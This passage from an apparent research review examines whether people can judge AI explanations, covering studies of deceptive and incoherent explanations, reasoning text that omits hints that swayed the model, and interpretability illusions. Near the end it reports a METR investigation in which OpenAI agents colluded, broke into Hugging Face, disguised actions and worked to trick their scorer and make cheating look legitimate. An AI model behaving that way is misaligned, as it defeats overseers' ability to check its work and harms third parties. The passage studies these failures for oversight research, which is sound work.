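Explanations lowered the acceptance threshold by about 0.25, with or without sources, and had no consistent effect on discrimination. Sources improved discrimination and barely changed the threshold. The effect of explanations matches the estimate for lay people in Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment.

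Participants also rated how well Theta had justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they saw an explanation without sources, their average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so how well justified an answer seemed did not help them spot Theta's errors.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 explanations for right answers did. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Two-thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, so readers could tell from the explanation alone that the answer was wrong. In another, Theta answered that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it answered that the platypus is the only mammal that does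 not give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas.

People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was contradictory (p = 0.002). Nineteen participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself, and one of them worked out that Brazil's share was closer to half. Si and colleagues had reported the same pattern in a smaller fact-checking study with 16 people per condition.

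So some readers notice contradictions and act on them. However, the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study occurred by chance in the explanations for three questions, which the analysis compared with the other nine. People might have agreed with Theta less on those three questions even if the explanations had been consistent, for instance because they already had some idea how large Brazil is. Ruling this out would require comparing a consistent and a contradictory explanation for the same answer, as it would for Lane and colleagues' narratives.

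The contradictory sentences also contained the facts that settle the question. A reader who saw "213 million" and "430 million" could divide one number by the other and get the right answer without considering whether the explanation was coherent. A contradiction without those facts, such as two incompatible remarks about how a population estimate was made, would better test whether incoherence itself puts people off.

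When an explanation refuted its own answer, participants still accepted the answer nearly 70% of the time. The researchers had expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, since the explanations were under 180 words long and needed no special knowledge, but they did not ask each participant whether they had. Some probably skimmed, and others may have seen the figures and decided that Theta had just made a minor mistake. On average, people rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 as justifications, only a little below the 5.59 for consistent ones. Wrong answers with neither an explanation nor sources averaged 2.81.

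### Reasons that do not support the conclusion

The parts of an explanation can fail to fit together even if they don't contradict each other. For example, an explanation might say that a headline about a city banning bicycles is true because the city had 40 bicycle accidents last year. The accidents are consistent with a ban but don't establish that there was one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people notice this kind of gap.

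The explanations came from GPT-3, an early large language model, which completed the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for news headlines. An explanation counted as honest if it supported the correct label and deceptive if it supported the wrong one. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw the AI's feedback on each, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation.

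The headline results below probably come from 589 people, the sample size given in the paper. The paper is inconsistent about the number of ratings, giving 11,780 in the abstract and both 23,840 and 23,980 in the methods. The smallest figure matches the number of headline ratings and equals 20 ratings from each of 589 people. The largest also includes 12,200 ratings of trivia statements, which would have required another 610 people at 20 ratings each.

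A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more inclined to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

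Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison was not preregistered, and it does not show that false arguments are inherently more convincing. If people's first ratings lean towards the truth, an honest explanation mostly confirms them, while a deceptive one has more room to change them.

To study coherence, Danry and colleagues broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion and classified it as logically valid or invalid. An explanation was valid if the truth of its statements would guarantee that the AI had labelled the headline correctly. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid (estimated effect −0.35, p = 0.02). The researchers conclude that a deceptive explanation needs valid logic to make people believe a false headline, and they recommend teaching people to recognise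 invalid arguments.

Their result for true headlines makes this conclusion doubtful. The deceptive explanation for a true headline argues that the headline is false, so if readers discount invalid arguments, belief in the headline should be higher after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. The reported estimate is in the opposite direction (−0.31), though it is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If both estimates measure the same thing, invalid explanations went with lower belief in the headline whether they argued that it was true or false, which we wouldn't expect if readers were checking the logic.

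Differences between headlines could have produced this pattern, because the ones with invalid explanations may have been less believable. The final set had 28 headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation, so no headline had both a valid and an invalid one. As in the experiment with Theta, the quality of the reasoning varied only because the model's output did.

### What happens when reviewers can open the evidence

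Half of Theta's answers came with links to accurate pages, so participants could have discovered most of its errors. They opened a link for only about a quarter of those answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not.

People chose whether to open a source, and those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful. Even so, they gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time after opening one. We don't know whether they found the relevant passage and rejected it, or looked at the wrong page and gave up. These figures also combine answers with and without an explanation, so we can't tell from them whether a coherent explanation made people discount what they had read.

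In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. They asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Participants could click to reveal two documents the AI had used, without leaving the window. For each claim, they chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research".

In the first version of the task, participants had to decide whether each claim was true. They read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim. The changes made the task more like a review of the AI's work, and also let doubtful participants respond without saying what was wrong.

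All participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest read only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents. For example, the AI judged false the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. The explanation cited a passage in one document showing that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation. The original author had said this only of badly placed windmills.

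Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. People who read an explanation checked less. Of those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who read explanations of the uncertainty. People who trusted the AI less reported using the documents more, and one of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

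| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

Participants distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, with no noticeable difference between the three groups, even though those who read explanations opened fewer documents. Relying on an explanation that quotes the relevant passage can be a sensible way to save time. One participant found that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

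Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That may be true, but every group could see the evidence, so the experiment can't show what difference seeing it made. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of explanations. People used wrong verdicts 4.0 percentage points more often with an explanation of the verdict than without one. That is close to the 4.6-point increase in agreement with wrong answers that Theta's explanations produced when there were no sources. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts each, an effect of that size would be hard to tell from chance.

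The difference in how often people looked at the evidence is harder to dismiss. In the Theta experiment, people followed a link to another website about a quarter of the time, while most people opened every document when the documents were one click away in the same window. The tasks differed in other ways too. The claims that came with documents were from fact-checkers and may have seemed more important than trivia, and the explanations referred to specific documents, which gave people a reason to look. Still, the low number of clicks in the Theta experiment doesn't prove that a coherent explanation satisfies people enough that they lose interest in the evidence.

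### Faulty explanations for right answers

A reviewer who overrules the AI because its explanation is bad will make a mistake if the AI's answer was right. Several experiments have deliberately set up this situation. In one, *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. A quarter of them worked alone. The others received labels from GPT-4o, which were always right, with no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one.

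Incorrect explanations described features of the wrong styles. For example, the correct label "Art Nouveau" might appear with a description that suits Art Deco. The researchers left out features that participants could rule out just by looking at the photograph, so participants needed some knowledge of the styles to notice the mismatch. They had read a description of each style at the start and could reopen it by clicking a button.

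People working alone classified 60.8% of the buildings correctly. With the AI's labels, accuracy was 87.9% without explanations, 92.5% with correct explanations and 86.0% with incorrect ones. The difference between correct and incorrect explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but incorrect explanations were not significantly worse than none. Every label was right, so accuracy with the AI's labels is also the rate at which people followed them. People followed a label about as often when its explanation did not fit it as when they saw no explanation.

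Participants then classified six more buildings without help and described the three styles in their own words. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6% on their descriptions, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the labels (p = 0.046). This suggests that some had absorbed the wrong reasons rather than recognising and disregarding them. But their score was not significantly below that of people who had read correct explanations or had worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues had also predicted that incorrect explanations would leave people worse at classifying buildings afterwards, and the data did not support this. Given these null results, the "misinformation effect" they report is weaker than the name suggests.

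In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, from the same research group, tested wrong answers and wrong explanations separately. They asked 136 people with varying experience of birdwatching to identify 12 birds from photographs, first without help and again after seeing the AI's answer and its explanation. Each person saw three birds for each combination of a right or wrong answer with a right or wrong explanation. The researchers report that wrong explanations affected both how people relied on the AI and how accurate they were. Here too, a "wrong" explanation was one that did not match the species the AI had named, so the conflict was with the AI's own answer.

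In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues studied explanations that agreed with the AI's advice but did not fit the case. In one puzzle, people had to find the odd one out in a list of words. The AI correctly picked "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when they were the names of flowers. The explanation supports the answer but conflicts with the list that people had just seen.

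Twenty-two master's students in artificial intelligence solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. The AI answered 13 of the puzzles correctly but gave misleading explanations for six of those. Students were less accurate on these six than on the seven with correct answers and good explanations (p < 0.001). Their confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets (p = 0.086).

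Cabitza and colleagues infer from students' stable confidence that they did not realise the explanations were misleading. They also propose that a bad explanation makes people wary of good advice, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The AI's advice was correct, so accuracy could fall only if students chose a different answer. Some may have noticed that the explanation was bad, wrongly concluded that the advice was bad too, and been just as confident in the answer they chose instead. Others may have applied the explanation's mistaken rule themselves and arrived at a different answer.

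The study is small, and the researchers call it exploratory. Each puzzle had only one version of its explanation, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers say these puzzles were easier, in which case the real effect would be larger than the one they measured.

### Is inconsistency a warning, or is its absence taken as proof?

These results may mean that reviewers sensibly treat a contradiction as a sign that something has gone wrong, and trust the AI less when they find one. A less favourable reading is that they treat the absence of contradictions as proof that the answer is right. Acceptance rates from two of the experiments help to compare these readings.

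| | No explanation | Explanation that fits | Explanation that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta's wrong answers | 73.2% | 83.3% | 69.7% |
| Followed correct labels for buildings | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |

In both experiments, people were more likely to accept an answer when its explanation fit. When the explanation did not fit, they were about as likely to accept the answer as when there was no explanation. In the first row, an explanation that "does not fit" is one that contradicts itself, and the figure for no explanation averages the answers with and without sources. The 3.5-point gap between those two figures could be due to chance, because only 155 answers had a contradictory explanation.

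This was reasonable behaviour for the buildings, since the labels were right regardless of the explanation. Bayes' rule implies the opposite pattern for Theta's answers. All of the explanations for right answers were consistent, and so were 9 of the 12 for wrong ones. A consistent explanation therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and should have moved an undecided reader from 50% to 57%. A contradictory explanation should have counted heavily against the answer, because in this set it never accompanied a right one. Instead, consistency raised agreement by 10 points, and contradiction hardly lowered it.

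These ratios come from only 24 explanations. The true share of wrong explanations that contradict themselves could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 57%, so a consistent explanation should raise an undecided reader's confidence in the answer from 50% to between 51% and 70%. Participants did not know the share either. ChatGPT wrote these explanations on request, to defend answers that may well have conflicted with what it had learned. That probably made contradictions more common than they are when a model's wrong answer matches what it learned. A model that has learned that Brazil has 300 million inhabitants will give that figure, and its explanation will be consistent.

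People can also agree with a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation, as they did in 78.2% of cases when Theta gave only the answer. So the table doesn't prove that anyone gave consistency a likelihood ratio above 1.33. To show that, the researchers would have had to measure beliefs before and after, as Khanna and colleagues did.

The two readings are compatible because a single habit could produce both results, and it can look like good judgement in one case and gullibility in another. A reviewer who accepts an explanation unless something in it looks wrong will reject the claim about Brazil but accept a consistent explanation of an equally false claim. How well the habit works depends on how many false explanations contain a visible flaw and how many of those flaws the reviewer notices.

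If every participant had spotted all three contradictions in Theta's answers and rejected the answers containing them, agreement with wrong answers that came with an explanation would have fallen only from 80% to about 62%. The remaining errors came with consistent explanations, so participants needed other evidence to find them. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for readers. This should help with contradictory explanations, but readers might think an explanation without highlights is more reliable than it is.

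### A coherent account against evidence the reviewer has seen

None of these experiments directly tested whether reviewers still find a coherent explanation convincing after reading good evidence against it, though three came close.

When Theta was wrong and participants opened an accurate source, many had both a coherent explanation and contrary evidence available. But participants chose whether to open the sources, the researchers did not record what they read, and some saw no explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, most people opened the documents, and the explanation always argued for the AI's verdict. People who read an explanation used wrong verdicts slightly more often than people who did not, but the difference could be chance. Each claim also had one fixed pair of documents, so the researchers could not compare the same explanation with and without evidence against it.

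The logic puzzles are the closest match, because the students had the contrary evidence in front of them without having to look for it. But that evidence counted only against the explanation, and the answer was right. A student who saw that the listed words were flowers had good reason to reject the AI's reasoning but none to reject its answer. A direct test would need puzzles that also contain evidence against the answer. The AI's explanations were also misleading on the six puzzles it got wrong, but those puzzles can't show what coherence contributed without a second set of wrong answers with less coherent explanations.

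Chen and colleagues showed language-model judges a detailed account next to a review that refuted it, and the judges still rejected nearly all of the wrong restaurant recommendations. Human reviewers might do equally well when the contrary evidence is that clear. The programme officer's costing is less decisive than a review stating that a restaurant lacks what the customer asked for, so a coherent rationale would have more influence in the officer's case, if it has any influence at all.

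## Can reviewers tell from stated reasoning how a model reached its answer?

The programme officer can tell from the staffing table that the grant model was wrong about the lone interviewer, but not whether that mistake led to the recommendation. That is a question about the explanation's faithfulness. Reasoning text seems to set out the model's steps in order, so it looks like a good place to check. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which of those steps mattered.

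### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy and colleagues say that one sentence influences a later one if deleting it changes what the later one says. They measured this in four steps:

1. A model solves a maths problem, and a second model splits its reasoning text into sentences.
2. The researchers choose a target sentence and delete one earlier sentence. They keep the problem and all the other sentences before the target.
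3. The model continues from the shortened text, and its next sentence becomes the new target.
4. A language model scores how similar the old and new targets are in meaning, from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less means that the deleted sentence influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more means that it did not.

If M stands for the next sentence the model writes, sentence *c* influences target *t* when these two differ in meaning:

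M(problem, all sentences before *t*)

M(problem, all sentences before *t* except *c*)

The researchers used two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 15 primary-school maths problems that both models solved correctly. Each model always produced its most likely next word, so random variation could not change the target.

They turned the results into 50 questions for 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed the reasoning text up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the new target began. The best scorers earned a bonus.

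In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Deleted sentence | Next sentence the model writes |
|---|---|
| A: remarks that James is doing sprints | Same meaning as before |
| B: repeats the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres | Same meaning as before |
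| C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | "So first, maybe I should find ..." |
| D: "First, let's understand the components here." | Same meaning as before |

The correct answer is C. A reader could easily choose B, the only option that mentions 60 metres.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often or took longer over a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but the measurements supported that choice on only 10 of those questions (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.

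Scores also differed by model, averaging 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3's. A score below chance suggests that some wrong options were especially attractive. But each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so a few unusual questions could have caused much of the difference.

### Does deleting a sentence measure the right thing?

Levy and colleagues conclude that the process people infer from a model's stated reasoning differs from the one the model followed. But deleting a filler sentence may change only the text the model writes next, not how it reaches its answer.

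In a question about a download interrupted by a computer restart, the model seems to have rewritten a sentence that the researchers removed. In the target sentence, the model asks whether the user loses all her progress. Most participants thought this depended on the sentence describing the restart, which the target is also about. The correct answer was a sentence in which the model says it will break the problem into parts. When the researchers removed that sentence, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step" instead. The researchers never offered the sentence immediately before the target as an option, because the model would tend to write it again, but here the same thing happened with a sentence three places back.

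In another question, the sentence "Wait, is that right?" depended on the solution's opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers removed those words, the model went straight to stating the total cost. Most participants thought "Wait, is that right?" depended on an earlier calculation of a discount. The researchers regenerated only that one sentence, not the rest of the solution, so we don't know whether removing the opening would have changed the answer.

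The measure can also miss sentences that matter. When the researchers deleted sentence B from the sprint text, the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even though the model needs the fact. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) raises a similar possibility for experiments that cut reasoning text short, since a model may be able to work out the same answer again from the remaining text.

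Levy and colleagues published four of the questions on which most participants chose the same wrong sentence. The right sentence was filler in two of them and a fact from the problem in the other two, so filler doesn't explain every mistake.

Another measure of influence also matches poorly with the logical connections that appear in the text. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares these connections with scores from a method called Thought Anchors, which stops the model from attending to an earlier sentence and records how much the probabilities of the words in a later sentence change. On competition maths problems, the scores were a poor guide to the connections. The weak relationship between them arose mainly because sentences close together tended to be connected on both measures. The mismatch is therefore less likely to come from deletion alone, although distance between sentences also adds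 noise to the scores.

Levy and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people cannot tell by reading which sentence prompted the next one, but weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model got its answer. To test the second claim, an experimenter could use harder problems, let the model continue to a final answer after each deletion, and ask participants which deletion had changed it. Participants may have chosen the sentence that gave the most sensible reason for the target sentence. Levy and colleagues did not vary how well the sentences fit together, but the new experiment could.

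### What reasoning text leaves out

Stated reasoning that omits what decided the answer will mislead even a reader who follows every step correctly. Researchers measure such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that someone favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a hint without mentioning it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested newer models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. This is a problem for reviewers, because Steyvers and colleagues found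 that longer explanations make people more confident.

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Hints changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the share of hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not apply to every model, but Young did not test the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

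The rate also depends on the kind of hint. Across the 12 models, it was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Anthropic's study, models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

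All of these rates depend on who or what judges whether a hint was acknowledged. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In one comparison, agreement between methods on sycophancy hints was barely better than chance, so the 53.9% figure is rough.

The line in the officer's instructions that calls the proposal "probably too ambitious" resembles a sycophancy hint. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the line swayed the grant model, and the model's reasoning text does not mention it. Suppose also that the model would never mention the line unless it had been swayed. If a swayed model acknowledges the line with probability *a*, Bayes' rule gives

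probability that the line swayed the model = (1 − *a*) / (2 − *a*)

| How often the model acknowledges an influence | Chance that the line swayed it, given no mention |
|---|---|
| 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 43% |
| 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 38% |
| 53.9% (sycophancy hints, all 12 models) | 32% |
| 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 9% |

If the last model's rationale didn't mention the line, the officer could reasonably take that as a sign that the line had played no part, but the same omission by Claude 3.7 Sonnet would mean very little. Reading the text more carefully wouldn't show the officer which row applies, because a well-argued rationale about interviewers would look the same in every case.

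Reviewers who see only the final answer will probably miss many influences that the reasoning text would have revealed. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it. A keyword search may also count a passing mention of a hint as an admission that it mattered.

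Reasoning text can be informative even if it is incomplete. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations helped observers predict the models' other answers. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that the text can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal process. However, a correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites experiments in which models solved mazes and answered questions correctly after writing invalid reasoning.

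### Convincing pictures of a model's workings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they do not have to rely on the model's own account. They still must judge whether a picture or description of its workings is right, and some convincing ones have turned out to be wrong.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on. They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps could not have shown what the model had learned. They looked sensible because they traced the outlines of objects, which people expect a model to rely on.

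A more recent experiment shows that training can make heat maps more plausible without changing much else. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image models to recognise items of clothing placed on unrelated backgrounds. They added shortcuts to the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the type of clothing. Models that learn the shortcut do badly when the square no longer matches.

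Dembinsky and colleagues then tried to correct the models in two ways. Some training methods rewarded a model when its heat map fell on the clothing. These methods raised a measure of the maps' plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Another method, which trained the model on images that showed only the clothing, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the model rely more on the clothing. A reviewer who saw the improved heat maps might conclude that a model had stopped using the coloured square when it had not.

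The result supports part of Agarwal and colleagues' claim about training. However, Dembinsky and colleagues rewarded agreement with an outline of the clothing, while language model training rewards whole responses that people prefer, so the size of the effect could be very different in language models.

Descriptions of single neurons have the same weakness. Researchers often label a neuron by looking for a common theme in the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT, an early language model from Google, using several collections of text. A neuron could appear to represent one simple idea in one collection and a different idea in another. Each theme was coherent but described a narrow sample of sentences.

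One remedy is to test descriptions by their predictions. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had a language model write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, then scored each one by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. A description can score well because it names something that merely tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to, and it may then fail on different text. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged this limit, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) also point it out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

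### Descriptions that a second model can decode

Šekrst and Geld focus mainly on a newer method from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder. It translates a model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, into a few English phrases. A copy of the model then reconstructs the numbers from the phrases, and training rewards phrases that make the reconstruction more accurate. On three Claude models, the reconstructed states captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

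Šekrst and Geld object that the copy only has to identify which state it is rebuilding, not what the state does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the copy can rebuild the state from the first part alone, the description scores equally well with or without the second. A false statement about the state's purpose could score just as well as a true one if its wording led the copy to similar numbers.

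They contrast this with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers had found a feature inside the model that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If their description of the feature had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way. Rebuilding an internal state from its description doesn't involve predicting what the model will do.

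Anthropic's own tests partly support the objection. The developers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the copy did. Removing true claims did the most damage, which suggests that the score depends partly on truth. But removing a false claim did more damage if it was close to the real subject than if it was unrelated, so false claims that are close to the subject can also raise the score. The proportion of invented details did not fall during training. None of these tests covered claims about what the model was thinking, the claims a reviewer would most want to check.

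The objection shows that a high score is not enough to make a description trustworthy, but it does not show that most descriptions are wrong. Several have passed independent checks. In one case, according to the descriptions, the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions and converted the difference into a change in the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In an auditing exercise, an AI agent used the method to find the cause of a model's hidden misbehaviour without seeing the data that had produced it. The developers advise users to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and to confirm what they find by other means.

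Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most. A researcher can check whether a model is planning to write "rabbit" by waiting to see which rhyme it writes. But to check a description of a model as believing it is being tested, a researcher can only change the conditions and see whether the description changes too. Even if it does, the state described might instead track something else that differs between tests and ordinary use, such as artificial wording.

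### Can people predict what the model will do?

A more practical way to test understanding is to measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal did this in 2020 with five kinds of explanation for models that classified text and tables. Few of the explanations clearly helped people predict the outputs, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help. This was an early experimental sign that people can be satisfied with an explanation without learning what they need to know from it.

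In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations. They asked 335 participants to predict how a model would classify wines, forests or people's incomes, based on five attributes. Some saw only the attributes. Others also saw importance scores, which show how much each attribute mattered, or attribution scores, which also show which way each attribute pushed the prediction. Everyone practised on 10 cases with feedback before being tested on new ones.

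Participants with attribution scores did significantly better than those with no explanation, and slightly better than those with importance scores. But this is only partial evidence of understanding. Attribution scores point towards one label or the other, so people could predict the model's output by adding up the bars on each side and choosing the larger total, without knowing why alcohol content or acidity mattered.

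In test cases where the experimenters took the explanations away, people who had practised with either kind of score still tended to do better than those who had never seen an explanation. This is a better sign of understanding, because it suggests they had learned something about the model.

In a smaller study, Rawshan and colleagues had asked 20 students to think aloud, then wrote a computer model of each strategy the students described. They fitted these models to the larger group's answers to infer how each person had reasoned. Among people who could see importance scores, a strategy that ignored the scores best fitted 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. In another 3% to 7%, people seemed to look only at the scores and ignore the wine itself, for instance by choosing one label whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol. One student had stopped using the scores because predictions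 based on them were sometimes wrong.

The strategies were inferred from 18 answers per session, and random guessing was the best-fitting model for about 14% of participants. Still, the results show that a reviewer can have a faithful explanation and not use it, or use it in a way its designers did not intend. The scores did not form a narrative, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use a written rationale with the same information.

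### Inferring the motives of AI agents

Investigators sometimes have to work out an AI system's motives after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software, and an automated scorer was supposed to judge the result. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

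METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, concluded that the attacking agents seemed to want information about how the scorer worked more than answers to their tasks. It based this partly on the agents' reasoning text. METR used other AI agents to read the records of 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour and label every motive the attackers expressed. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When METR asked for one main motive per attacker, about 60% were labelled as wanting to understand or gain access to the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

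METR had other evidence. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they held back from relying on them because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Information about the scorer could therefore have been very useful to them, while more answers would have been of limited use.

The agents also sent over 70,000 messages and files. By July 10, most of their messages were about ways to trick the scorer. One agent that coordinated much of the work sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about ways to make cheating look legitimate.

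Some agents also volunteered for experiments to learn about the scorer, even though these could make them fail their own tasks. Several crashed or ended their runs while sending information to the others. These actions are harder to dismiss as evidence of interest in the scorer than stated reasoning is, because an agent that only claimed to be interested would have had little reason to give up its own chance of success.

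These pieces of evidence support one another, but they are not independent in the way Lewis's argument about witnesses requires. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and they read one another's messages, so 97 agents expressing the same motive should count for much less than 97 separate witnesses would. The messages and the reasoning text also came from the same agents, so an agent that was mistaken about why it was acting could have repeated the mistake in both.

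The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because at least 7% contained actions that agents had disguised. However, METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, and whenever they gave a reason for wanting to falsify a record, they mentioned the scorer, not human investigators. This is some reason to take their reasoning seriously, but METR's evidence for this came largely from the reasoning itself.

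METR's AI analysts were another source of error, as they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent described a malicious code change in innocent-sounding terms, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. METR worried that such summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The analysts may have been persuaded by accounts that made sense on the agents' own terms, though METR did not test why they made these mistakes.

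The agents' messages, assignments and risky experiments are strong evidence that they wanted to cheat the scorer. It is less certain that they attacked Hugging Face more for information about the scorer than for solutions, because that claim depends more on labels METR had not checked and on an argument about what would have been useful to the agents. An investigator could test the claim by telling new copies of the agents exactly how the scorer worked and seeing whether they still joined the attack in a simulation. METR could not do this because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and restricted access to it.

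## Do stated standards reduce the pull of coherence in courts, hiring and intelligence analysis?

A *stated standard* is a rule, threshold or list of criteria that someone announces before the reviewer judges a case. Courts, recruiters and intelligence agencies were using such standards long before anyone reviewed AI explanations. The experiments on standards described below come from those fields, and none involved an AI system.

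A standard can work in three ways. The foundation could set its programme officer's acceptance threshold by telling the officer to follow the grant model only when at least 80% sure that it is right. It could fix the criteria by ruling that only the budget, the method and the applicants' record count. Or it could change how the officer weighs evidence by requiring a written case for funding a proposal before the officer can reject it.

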